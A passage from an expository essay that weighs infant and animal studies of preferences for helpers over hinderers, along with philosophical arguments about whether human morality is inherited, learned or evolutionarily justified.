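Newborns also have social preferences that require less interpretation. They look longer at faces than at scrambled faces, and at people looking towards them than at people looking away. In a recent experiment cited by Geraci and colleagues, newborns watched moving dots that marked the joints of a walking adult. They looked more at a figure that seemed to walk towards them than at one that seemed to walk away or at scrambled dots that approached. These findings make it more credible that newborns notice approach between two balls. But the walkers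 approached the babies themselves, so a preference for them could be entirely self-interested.

Researchers can control the experience of chicks much better than that of babies, because they can keep chicks from seeing anything relevant between hatching and the test. Geraci and colleagues describe one experiment in which female chicks without such visual experience approached moving dots that depicted two hens face to face rather than back to back. In another, inexperienced female chicks seemed to avoid an aggressive character more than its victim.

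These experiments suggest that an animal's brain can distinguish kinds of social interaction without first learning to by watching them. They are weaker evidence that humans inherited the same ability, because the lineages of birds and mammals separated more than 300 million years ago and could have evolved similar abilities independently. A chick that keeps away from an aggressor may just be avoiding danger. To separate fear from an interest in how others behave, researchers would have to give chicks a choice between a helper and a character that fails to help but poses no threat.

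### Bonobos that chose the hinderer

Bonobos and chimpanzees are our closest living relatives. Bonobos seemed likely to favour helpers because they are unusually tolerant for apes and will share food even with strangers. In *Bonobos Prefer Individuals that Hinder Others over Those that Help*, Krupenye and Hare (2018) tested 43 bonobos, aged 4 to 19, in four experiments at a sanctuary in the Democratic Republic of Congo.

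In the first, 24 bonobos watched cartoons closely modelled on the 2007 hill experiment. The experimenter then placed paper cut-outs of the helper and the hinderer on pieces of apple, and each bonobo reached for one. It received the same food whichever it chose. Over four choices each, the bonobos picked the hinderer 62.5% of the time (*p* = 0.011). Eleven of them favoured the hinderer, two favoured the helper, and the other 11 split their choices evenly. When the climber was a lifeless circle, they chose the character that pushed it down only 44% of the time, so they were not simply attracted to downward pushes.

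In the second experiment, one person dropped a toy, another picked it up and tried to return it, and a third snatched it away. The helper and the snatcher then each offered the bonobo a piece of apple. The 22 bonobos approached the snatcher 55% of the time, which did not differ significantly from chance. The 14 adults did so 61% of the time (*p* = 0.047), while the younger bonobos had no clear preference. Krupenye and Hare separated the age groups because only adults had shown a significant preference in the first experiment. The adults' result in the second experiment only just reached significance.

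In the third experiment, 18 adult bonobos first chose four times between two people who had not yet done anything. If a bonobo favoured one person, that person became the helper. After watching the scenes with the toy, the bonobos chose four more times. Ten chose the hinderer more often than before, and three chose the hinderer less often. Krupenye and Hare treat this as a replication, but bonobos choosing at random would produce almost the same result. An indifferent bonobo might happen to choose one person three times out of four. That person would become the helper, and the bonobo's next four choices would on average be evenly divided, which would look like a shift towards the hinderer. If all 18 chose at random throughout, we should expect about ten to shift towards the hinderer and three to shift away. The shift is therefore not good evidence of a preference unless the bonobos' first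 choices reflected firm likings.

The fourth experiment tested whether bonobos prefer dominant characters. Two cartoon characters competed for the same spot, and one repeatedly pushed the other out of it. Twenty-four bonobos chose the winner 60% of the time. In a control film, the characters made the same movements at different times, so neither seemed to displace the other, and the bonobos had no significant preference. Krupenye and Hare suggest that bonobos like hinderers because hinderers look dominant. Wild bonobos often beg for food from high-ranking individuals, even when they could easily get the same food themselves, and primates that intervene in fights often support the winner. But only eight of the bonobos chose the winner more often than the other character, so Krupenye and Hare think dominance may explain only part of the preference for hinderers.

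If they are right, bonobos and humans may both look for valuable partners but value different things in them. A bonobo may gain more from an ally who gets his way than from a kind one. If our ancestors' bands united against bullies, as Boehm thinks, an alliance with a bully would have been much riskier for them. In WGBH's *Unlike Humans, Bonobos Shun Helpers and Befriend Bullies* (2018), the Yale psychologist Laurie Santos similarly suggests that a species' ecology can help explain its social preferences. Such a difference between species would fit partner choice theory better than the idea that social animals in general tend to like those who are nice to others.

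However, Krupenye and Hare compared adult bonobos with human infants, and the youngest bonobo they tested was four years old. Adult bonobos have had years to find out what happens to those who stay close to dominant individuals, so they may have learned to favour hinderers. Younger bonobos showed no clear preference, which is consistent with this explanation but could also be because fewer of them were tested. The contrast with humans is also less certain now that infants in 37 laboratories have chosen the helper and the hinderer about equally often.

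### Monkeys, dogs and generous strangers

In *Tonkean macaques do not prefer the helper or the hinderer*, Hirel, Meunier and colleagues (2025) showed the cartoons from the bonobo study to 12 monkeys near Strasbourg. Tonkean macaques are also tolerant and keep track of other monkeys' friendships. Each monkey made four choices, for a total of 26 for the helper and 22 for the hinderer. When the climber was a lifeless circle, they chose the upward pusher 21 times and the downward pusher 27 times. Neither result differed significantly from chance or from the other.

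This result is mainly evidence against large preferences. If the 48 choices were independent, the true rate of choosing the helper could be between about 40% and 67%. That range includes a weak preference for helpers like the one Tan estimated for infants, but narrowly excludes a preference for hinderers as strong as the bonobos'. Repeated choices by the same monkey are not fully independent, so the real uncertainty is greater.

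The macaques may also not have understood the films. They watched only about 40% of the time, even though the experimenter called them or showed them food when they looked away. Hirel and colleagues note that these monkeys may not recognise shapes with toy eyes as living characters, or connect a shape on a screen with its paper cut-out. Krupenye and Hare did not report how long the bonobos watched, so we can't tell whether the species differed in their preferences or attention.

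Studies of other animals have produced equally mixed results. In a puppet version of the hill scenario, dogs showed no preference between the helper and the hinderer. Bottlenose dolphins that watched adapted cartoons could tell helpful from harmful behaviour and seemed to expect others to associate with the helpful character. In other experiments reviewed by Hirel and colleagues, capuchins and dogs avoided people who had refused to help someone, while cats and horses did not favour helpers over people who had not helped.

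Great apes seem to do better when the helpful act involves food. *The Origin of Social Evaluation, Social Eavesdropping, Reputation Formation, Image Scoring* describes experiments in which apes watched someone beg from two people. One gave food, and the other refused or stopped the first from giving. The apes could then approach either person. Chimpanzees and orangutans preferred the generous person in some of these experiments, but bonobos did not. An ape that begs from a generous stranger has learned about her by watching how she treats others, which is the basis of reputation, but it may want only the food. The hill scenario tests evaluation better because the helper never gives anyone food, though apes and monkeys may have little interest in it for the same reason.

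### Chimpanzees and students

The most important missing comparison is with chimpanzees, and a recent experiment supplies only part of it. *The perception of prosocial agents by chimpanzees and humans* (Brocard, Berton and colleagues, 2025) tested four chimpanzees at Basel Zoo and 16 Swiss university students. The participants watched 200 five-second clips in which one individual did something to another, such as grooming, touching or hitting. The clips showed humans, chimpanzees, gorillas, orangutans and other animals. After each clip, the viewer touched one of the two individuals on the screen. The chimpanzees got food whichever one they touched, and the students had been told there was no right answer.

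Thirty other people rated how much each action benefited its recipient, on a scale from 1 to 6. With each additional point, viewers became 2.7 percentage points more likely to touch the individual that had acted rather than the recipient. Across the whole scale, this would add up to about 13 percentage points. The effect is small but fairly clear, with a 90% credible interval from 1.3 to 4.1 percentage points for each step. Brocard and colleagues found no reliable difference between chimpanzees and humans. They conclude that both species perceive kind and unkind behaviour similarly, but that humans have evolved to act differently on what they perceive.

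The data support this only weakly. The students supplied four-fifths of the choices, so the overall effect mostly reflects human behavior. The estimated difference between the species was 3.6 percentage points, but the 90% credible interval ran from about 16 points in one direction to 11 in the other, so a substantial difference remains possible. The students also had no strong preference for kind over aggressive individuals, which surprised the researchers. If the test barely detects a preference that most people would say they have, a similar result in chimpanzees does not show that they share it.

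The chimpanzees also never chose between a helper and a hinderer. In a clip of grooming, for example, they chose between the groomer and the one being groomed. Viewers may have touched aggressors less often because they disliked them, were wary of them or felt drawn to their victims. Viewers were also more likely to choose whichever individual moved more or was closer to the centre of the screen. Brocard and colleagues adjusted for these features and argue that a simple attraction to movement should not vary with how kind the action was. That is reasonable, provided that the kind and unkind clips did not differ in movement in unmeasured ways.

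### How old could the preference be?

Humans, chimpanzees and bonobos last shared an ancestor about six million years ago, according to WGBH. Chimpanzees and bonobos separated from each other much more recently. Suppose that humans really do have an inherited preference for helpers and that bonobos have an inherited preference for hinderers. A test of chimpanzees with the hill films would then help to work out which species changed:

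| If chimpanzees favour | The simplest history |
|---|---|
| Helpers | The common ancestor already favoured helpers, and bonobos changed |
| Hinderers | Either humans changed, or the shared ancestors of chimpanzees and bonobos did |
| Neither | Humans and bonobos each acquired a preference, if their common ancestor had none |

Gorillas and orangutans could help decide between the possibilities in the second row because their lines branched off earlier, and monkeys could do the same for the third. If macaques truly have no preference, the common ancestor of apes and humans is more likely to have had none either, but data from 12 inattentive monkeys are weak evidence for that conclusion.

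Krupenye and Hare favour the view that the preference for helpers evolved in humans after our lineage split from that of chimpanzees and bonobos, but they accept that chimpanzee data are needed to tell whether humans or bonobos have changed more. Brocard and colleagues' results are compatible with this view, because our common ancestor could have distinguished kind from unkind behaviour without preferring those who were kind to others. That preference could have evolved later in humans.

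This reasoning can show when the preference evolved only if each species inherited its own version. If experience teaches bonobos to seek favour with powerful individuals and human children to like helpful ones, the difference may reflect how they live rather than genetic change. It would help to test very young apes, ideally in groups that differ in how their dominant members behave, and to test adult humans with the same films and four choices. If bonobos came to favour hinderers only in groups where hinderers did well, experience would be the more likely explanation.

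## Whether an early bias would show that morality is inherited

If laboratories around the world replicated the newborn experiment, and older babies reliably reached for the helper, psychologists would know that humans favour helpers from their first week of life. To conclude that morality is inherited, they would still have to show that the bias is unlearned, that it is moral, and that natural selection favoured it because of its effects.

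### From early to unlearned

A baby's age matters because it limits what the baby could have learned, but babies learn quickly. Heyes cites research by Aslin, Saffran and Newport on eight-month-olds, who heard a few minutes of made-up words run together without pauses and worked out which syllables belonged together. A baby who can do this could probably also notice, over months of being fed and carried, that good things tend to happen around people who help.

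Learning begins before birth. In a 1986 experiment by DeCasper and Spence, pregnant women read a passage aloud every day for the last six weeks of pregnancy. Their newborns later changed how they sucked in order to hear that passage instead of an unfamiliar one. But a fetus hears a good deal and sees almost nothing, so prenatal learning can explain a newborn's preference for a voice much better than its preference for a film. Prenatal learning would do little to explain a preference for a film in which one grey ball pushes another uphill, even if a fetus learns something about blocked movement by kicking against the wall of the womb.

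Learning is therefore a weak explanation for what the five-day-olds did. Hamlin told UBC Psychology that they were very unlikely to have learned the preference "entirely from experience", though she added that the study does not settle the debate. The preference could still be partly learned. Newborns might start with an unlearned interest in things that respond to each other, and learn within days which responses usually lead to something pleasant.

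Premature babies could help separate the effects of maturation and experience. By its due date, a baby born six weeks early has had six weeks of faces, feeding and handling that a baby born on time has not. If both showed the bias equally strongly soon after their due dates, the extra experience would seem to make little difference. If the bias were much stronger in the premature babies, learning would be more plausible. The comparison would be imperfect because premature babies often spend those weeks in hospital and may have medical problems.

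It is just as risky to infer that a trait is learned because it appears late. Beards appear late, but nobody learns to grow one. Knowledge may mature late too, but Carruthers sets this possibility aside because it is hard to distinguish from learning. Experience can also affect when a trait appears without supplying its content. Girls whose fathers do not live at home tend to have their first period earlier, but they do not learn to menstruate from their fathers' absence. Similarly, if children everywhere began to feel obligations at about three, they might have learned to from the scoldings they had received by then, or the scoldings might only have affected the timing.

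### From unlearned to moral

Even an unlearned liking for helpers need not be a moral judgment. Prinz ties moral judgment to anger and guilt, so he would not count every strong reaction as moral. You may feel disgusted when a friend accidentally cuts her finger, but you would not feel guilty about cutting your own, so the disgust is not moral. Prinz also thinks moral concern extends to events that do not involve us. Babies who avoid a hinderer meet this condition because they are only bystanders, but nobody has shown that they feel worse after hindering someone themselves.

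Kind behaviour does not require moral judgment either. Nichols describes a 1964 experiment in which monkeys pulled a chain to get food. The experimenters then set the chain to give another monkey an electric shock as well, and most of the monkeys consistently went hungry rather than pull it. Prinz suggests that they may have been afraid of being shocked themselves, since another animal's scream is a good sign of danger. But even if they cared about the other monkey, they could have refused without thinking that pulling the chain was wrong.

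An inherited liking for helpers could contribute to morality in two ways. It might be an early form of moral approval, which children later refine and put into words. Or it might only lead babies to watch helping for longer, so that they learn more about it, including how adults react to it, and may eventually learn from them that helping is good. In that case, the moral judgment itself would not be inherited.

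Infants' preferences look more like moral judgments when they depend on others' intentions. According to Woo and colleagues, eight-month-olds preferred a puppet that had tried and failed to help open a box to one that had tried and failed to keep it shut, but five-month-olds did not. The older babies had more time to learn that intentions matter, so the result is better evidence that the preference is moral than that it is unlearned.

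### From unlearned to adaptation

Prinz explains that fleas in a flea circus appear to play catch because the trainer coats a tiny ball with a chemical they dislike, so each flea that touches the ball kicks it away towards another. Natural selection favoured the dislike of the chemical, but not the game. Human speech may depend on a similar accident. People seem to inherit the ability to hear speech sounds in sharply separate categories, but chinchillas and some birds also hear human speech this way, so the ability probably did not evolve for language.

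The bias towards helpers could be a by-product of this kind. Selection may have favoured an interest in coordinated movement because it drew babies' attention to people who responded to them, and films of helping may trigger that interest. Or babies may like to watch anyone complete an action successfully, because competent people are worth learning from. Either way, the bias would be unlearned, but selection would have favoured the interest behind it for some reason other than helping anyone to evaluate helpers.

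To rule out these explanations, researchers would have to show that the bias is better suited to choosing companions than a side effect would be. They could have one character move in step with the climber but leave it stuck, while another moves out of step but frees it. They could also show babies a clumsy helper and a skilful hinderer. If babies favoured the more helpful character each time, neither coordination nor competence would explain their choice.

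Comparisons between species could test one version of the adaptation hypothesis. If the bias evolved because human babies had to find willing carers among several adults, marmoset infants might have it too, since their fathers and older siblings carry them. Chimpanzee infants would have less use for it because their mothers provide most of their care. But even clear evidence of this difference would show only that the bias is an adaptation for choosing carers or companions. Whether it is also part of a moral sense depends on how children later use it.

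### The argument that children know too much

Some nativists don't rely on babies at all. They argue that older children have moral knowledge that they could not have learned from what they saw and heard. Philosophers call this an argument from the poverty of the stimulus. A set of lecture notes titled *Appendix* breaks it into steps, which come down to four:

1. Children acquire a certain piece of knowledge.
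2. To learn it from experience alone, they would need a certain kind of evidence.
3. They do not get that evidence.
4. Something unlearned must therefore have guided them.

The linguist Noam Chomsky made arguments of this form famous. He held that children master grammar even though the speech they hear is too fragmentary to teach it, so they must be born with a universal grammar that limits the possible grammars. The argument is controversial even for language. The lecture notes quote two critics who wrote in 2002 that it lacked a single good example, and add that researchers have found just one since.

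John Mikhail, Susan Dwyer and Marc Hauser applied the idea to morality. Mikhail's main evidence concerns the doctrine of double effect, which *Learning Moral Rules* (2018) also discusses. Under this doctrine, harm can be permissible as a side effect of doing good even where the same harm would be wrong as a means. Most people would divert a runaway trolley from five people onto a track where it will kill one, but most would not push someone in front of it to stop it. Few parents explain the difference. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, note that young children seldom receive explicit moral instruction, and that it usually amounts to "no!" or "don't!"

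Hauser proposed that children inherit a moral grammar that disposes them to develop particular rules, such as a ban on sex between siblings. But Rex and Abrantes (2016), in *Moral Nativism*, found little evidence that moral judgment works like Chomsky's grammar, in which experience only sets a few switches, such as whether prepositions come before or after nouns. They do think that people learn some moral lessons easily, which suggests that the brain is somehow prepared for them.

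### Kicking strangers and wearing pyjamas

Dwyer's version of the argument concerns the distinction between moral and conventional rules. Psychologists usually look for three differences. People think breaking a moral rule is more serious, explain what is wrong with it by pointing to the harm to a victim, and think it would still be wrong if an authority allowed it. Kicking strangers meets all three conditions, whereas wearing pyjamas to the office meets none and becomes acceptable if the boss allows it.

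Dwyer observes that children start to make this distinction when they are between two and three years old, although parents punish both kinds of offence and never explain the difference. Parents also raise children in very different ways, yet children all over the world seem to arrive at the same distinction. She concludes that the capacity to make it is innate.

Prinz doubts that the three differences define morality. Eating the last biscuit without offering to share it is morally wrong but not serious, while going to work naked is serious but breaks only a convention. Many Jews regard certain dietary laws as binding only because God commanded them, but don't consider them mere etiquette. These examples show that the boundary between morality and convention is unclear in some cases, but they don't explain how two-year-olds could notice even the clear ones.

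Prinz's better reply is that parents do teach the distinction, by reacting differently to the two kinds of offence. Studies have found that parents tend to respond to moral offences by asserting their power and appealing to rights, and to breaches of convention by appealing to social order. At a party, Prinz watched four children aged about 18 months. The parents angrily scolded any child who hurt another and demanded an apology, but they never got angry about bad manners. Other children also teach the difference, since they may laugh at a child who comes to school in pyjamas and hit back at one who starts fights.

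This shows that children have richer evidence than Dwyer assumed, which weakens the third step of her argument, but it does not show that they use that evidence. The studies Prinz cites were of parents of three-year-olds, who already make the distinction, so for younger children he relies partly on what he saw at the party. Researchers could test his explanation by finding parents who react to bad manners and hitting in much the same way, and checking whether their children take longer to tell the two apart. His explanation also leaves open why parents almost everywhere are angrier about hitting than about bad manners. He would answer that no society could last without rules against harming its members, and that people who grow fond of each other tend to make such rules.

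The most dramatic case of moral knowledge without moral teaching is probably Victor, a boy of about twelve who emerged from a French forest in 1799 after apparently growing up alone. His teacher, the physician Jean Itard, once tested his sense of justice by punishing him for doing his lessons well. Itard threw the boy's books around the room and dragged him towards a dark closet. Victor usually accepted punishment, but this time he fought back and bit Itard's hand, which delighted Itard. But as Prinz points out, Itard had already spent a long time punishing Victor for stealing, so the boy may have learned what punishment was for. He may also have been furious because he expected praise. Rats can also react violently when punishment suddenly replaces a reward.

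### Working out what a rule covers

Shaun Nichols and his colleagues have a more general answer to the argument. They think children can learn subtle moral distinctions from a few examples by ordinary statistical reasoning. *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, by Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, bases this account on the size principle, which also helps explain how children learn words. If several rules fit the examples equally well, the rule that covers the fewest cases is the most likely, and it gains further support with every example that fits.

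Partington and colleagues tested this with an imaginary island of 20 Glerks and 80 Hibbles. Seven of the Glerks and 28 of the Hibbles wear ribbons. Participants see four Glerks with ribbons and learn that each is breaking a rule. The rule might forbid ribbons to everyone or only to Glerks. If it applies to everyone, there are 35 rule-breakers, and a randomly chosen one has a 1 in 5 chance of being a Glerk. The chance that four independent choices are all Glerks is then 1 in 625 (1/5 × 1/5 × 1/5 × 1/5). If the rule applies only to Glerks, all four must be Glerks. Someone who began with no opinion should therefore think the narrow rule 625 times as likely as the general one, even though nobody has said that Hibbles may wear ribbons.

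The same reasoning might explain moral distinctions. *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules* (May, 2023) contrasts a pupil who makes a classmate cry on purpose, to create a diversion, with one who sets off the fire alarm knowing that it will make the classmate cry. The harms people intend are a subset of those they foresee. If a child hears only about intentional wrongdoing, the size principle favours a rule that prohibits only intentional harm. The child would then have learned part of the doctrine of double effect without anyone explaining it. Similarly, a child who hears only about people breaking promises will infer a rule against breaking them, but not a duty to prevent others from doing so.

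Adults follow the size principle only roughly. In an experiment with 480 adults, those who saw Glerks as a 20% minority applied the rule to a Hibble 28% of the time, and those who saw them as an 80% majority did so 48% of the time. The difference is in the predicted direction, but an ideal learner with no initial opinion would give the general rule a probability of about 0.2% in the first case and 29% in the second. Partington and colleagues suggest that people start out expecting rules to apply to everyone, but no single starting assumption can explain both figures. To reach 28% in the first case, a learner would have to start out thinking the general rule about 240 times as likely as the narrow one, and would then reach 99% in the second. Either people's starting assumptions differ widely, or people do not treat the examples as random.

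They may be right not to. The calculation assumes that someone picks the examples at random from everything the rule forbids, but parents mostly react to what their children have just done. Toddlers often hit and rarely stand by while others hit, so a child who hears only about hitting has learned little about whether standing by is allowed. May adds that many everyday wrongs are omissions or side effects, such as unpaid debts and forgotten birthdays. Children need evidence to learn these broader rules too.

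It is also unclear whether children use the size principle early enough. In a second experiment, 120 children took the same test. Seven- and eight-year-olds applied the rule only to Glerks in 33% of interpretable trials when Glerks were the minority, and in 18% when they were the majority. Among five- and six-year-olds the figures were 8% and 15%, so their judgments did not follow the principle, although the rules they stated in their own words were somewhat more sensitive to group size. Yet Dahl and Srinivasan report that children distinguish morality from convention at three or four. Three- and four-year-olds use similar reasoning to work out what someone likes. If a person picks only blue flowers from a box of mostly red circles, they infer that the person prefers blue flowers. They may be able to reason this way about rules too, but this experiment does not show it.

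*Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (Ayars and Nichols, 2017) discusses earlier experiments in which participants saw one person intentionally cause a forbidden outcome. Participants inferred from this single example that the rule prohibited causing the outcome but not allowing it. This bias might be innate, but Ayars and Nichols think people learn it from the rules they already know, most of which are about what people do. To test this, researchers could first teach people several rules about preventing outcomes. If those people then expected the next rule to be about preventing something too, that would show that learning can at least change the bias.

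Nichols's work shows that moral distinctions can be subtle and untaught without being innate, so the argument from the poverty of the stimulus is inconclusive. But his work leaves a good deal unexplained that could be innate. A child can use the size principle to choose between possible rules only if she can already think of those rules, which requires distinguishing doing from allowing and intended harm from foreseen harm. These distinctions concern action in general, so they might be innate even if no moral rule is. The size principle also doesn't explain why anyone feels bound by a rule, only what the rule covers.

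### What babies can tell us about evolution

If the bias were an adaptation, it might seem to support one account of how morality evolved over the others. The table lists what five accounts imply. Some entries are inferences, because few of these theorists were thinking about infants.

| Account | Age of onset | Impartiality | Reputation | Obligation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner choice | Whenever choosing companions is useful | Fair terms for any possible partner | Children judge others before managing their own image | Follows from caring about fairness |
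| Joint work and group norms | About three for partners, three to five for groups | Among partners, then across the group | Matters more as children identify with a group | Central, and owed to partners first |
| Punishment by the band | After infancy, when misconduct becomes risky | Not essential | A bad name is dangerous | Shame at breaking the band's rules |
| Choosing sides | Later than kindness | Central, with one rule for friends and strangers | Others notice whose side one takes | Mainly a demand on others |
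| Learning and culture | Depends on experience | Varies between societies | Children learn to seek approval | Children learn it from adults' reactions |

A bias in newborns would fit the partner choice account most easily, but it would not be evidence against the other accounts. Even its link with partner choice is weak, because Woo and colleagues accept that very young children may have little use for a moral sense as long as their carers have one.

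Infants' partiality does not settle whether morality is inherited either. Woo and colleagues describe an experiment in which white 15-month-olds preferred a fair person to an unfair one when both were white, but not when the fair person was Asian and the unfair one white. Babies looking for allies would be expected to respond this way. Hamlin similarly thinks that a tendency to like the enemies of one's enemies would have been more useful to our ancestors than a sense of who deserves punishment, because it works against anyone likely to cause harm, including outsiders. But the babies in the experiment might have responded the same way if they had simply learned to trust familiar-looking people.

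Babies can reveal even less about reputation and obligation, because they cannot apologise, make excuses or try to look good. The accounts differ more in what they imply about children between two and five. If children condemned a best friend for taking a stranger's toy before they felt bound by their own agreements, Tomasello would be wrong to think that obligation starts between partners. If they still excused their friends long after learning the rule against taking toys, it would be hard to believe that moral judgment evolved to make people take sides impartially.

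### Origins and justification

Even a complete evolutionary history of morality would not tell us whether our moral beliefs are true. Selection may have made us favour our own group as well as helpful people, but that would not make favouritism right. Some philosophers argue that an evolved origin would undermine moral beliefs. Richard Joyce asks us to imagine discovering that someone once slipped us a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost at Waterloo. We should then stop trusting the belief until we find independent evidence, and Joyce thinks we are in a similar position if selection gave us moral beliefs because they were useful, whether or not they were true. Sharon Street directs her argument at moral realists, who hold that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks. She argues that if selection shaped our values independently of such truths, a match between the two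 would be a remarkable coincidence. Realists could say that our ancestors survived because they grasped moral truths, but Street thinks it is simpler and better to explain our values by the fact that certain attitudes led people to have more surviving children. The realist David Enoch replies that the match need not be a coincidence. If survival is generally good, and selection favoured beliefs that promote survival, it will have pushed our beliefs roughly towards the truth. Enoch has to assume that survival is good, which is one of the beliefs in question, but we also have to rely on our senses to check whether they are reliable.
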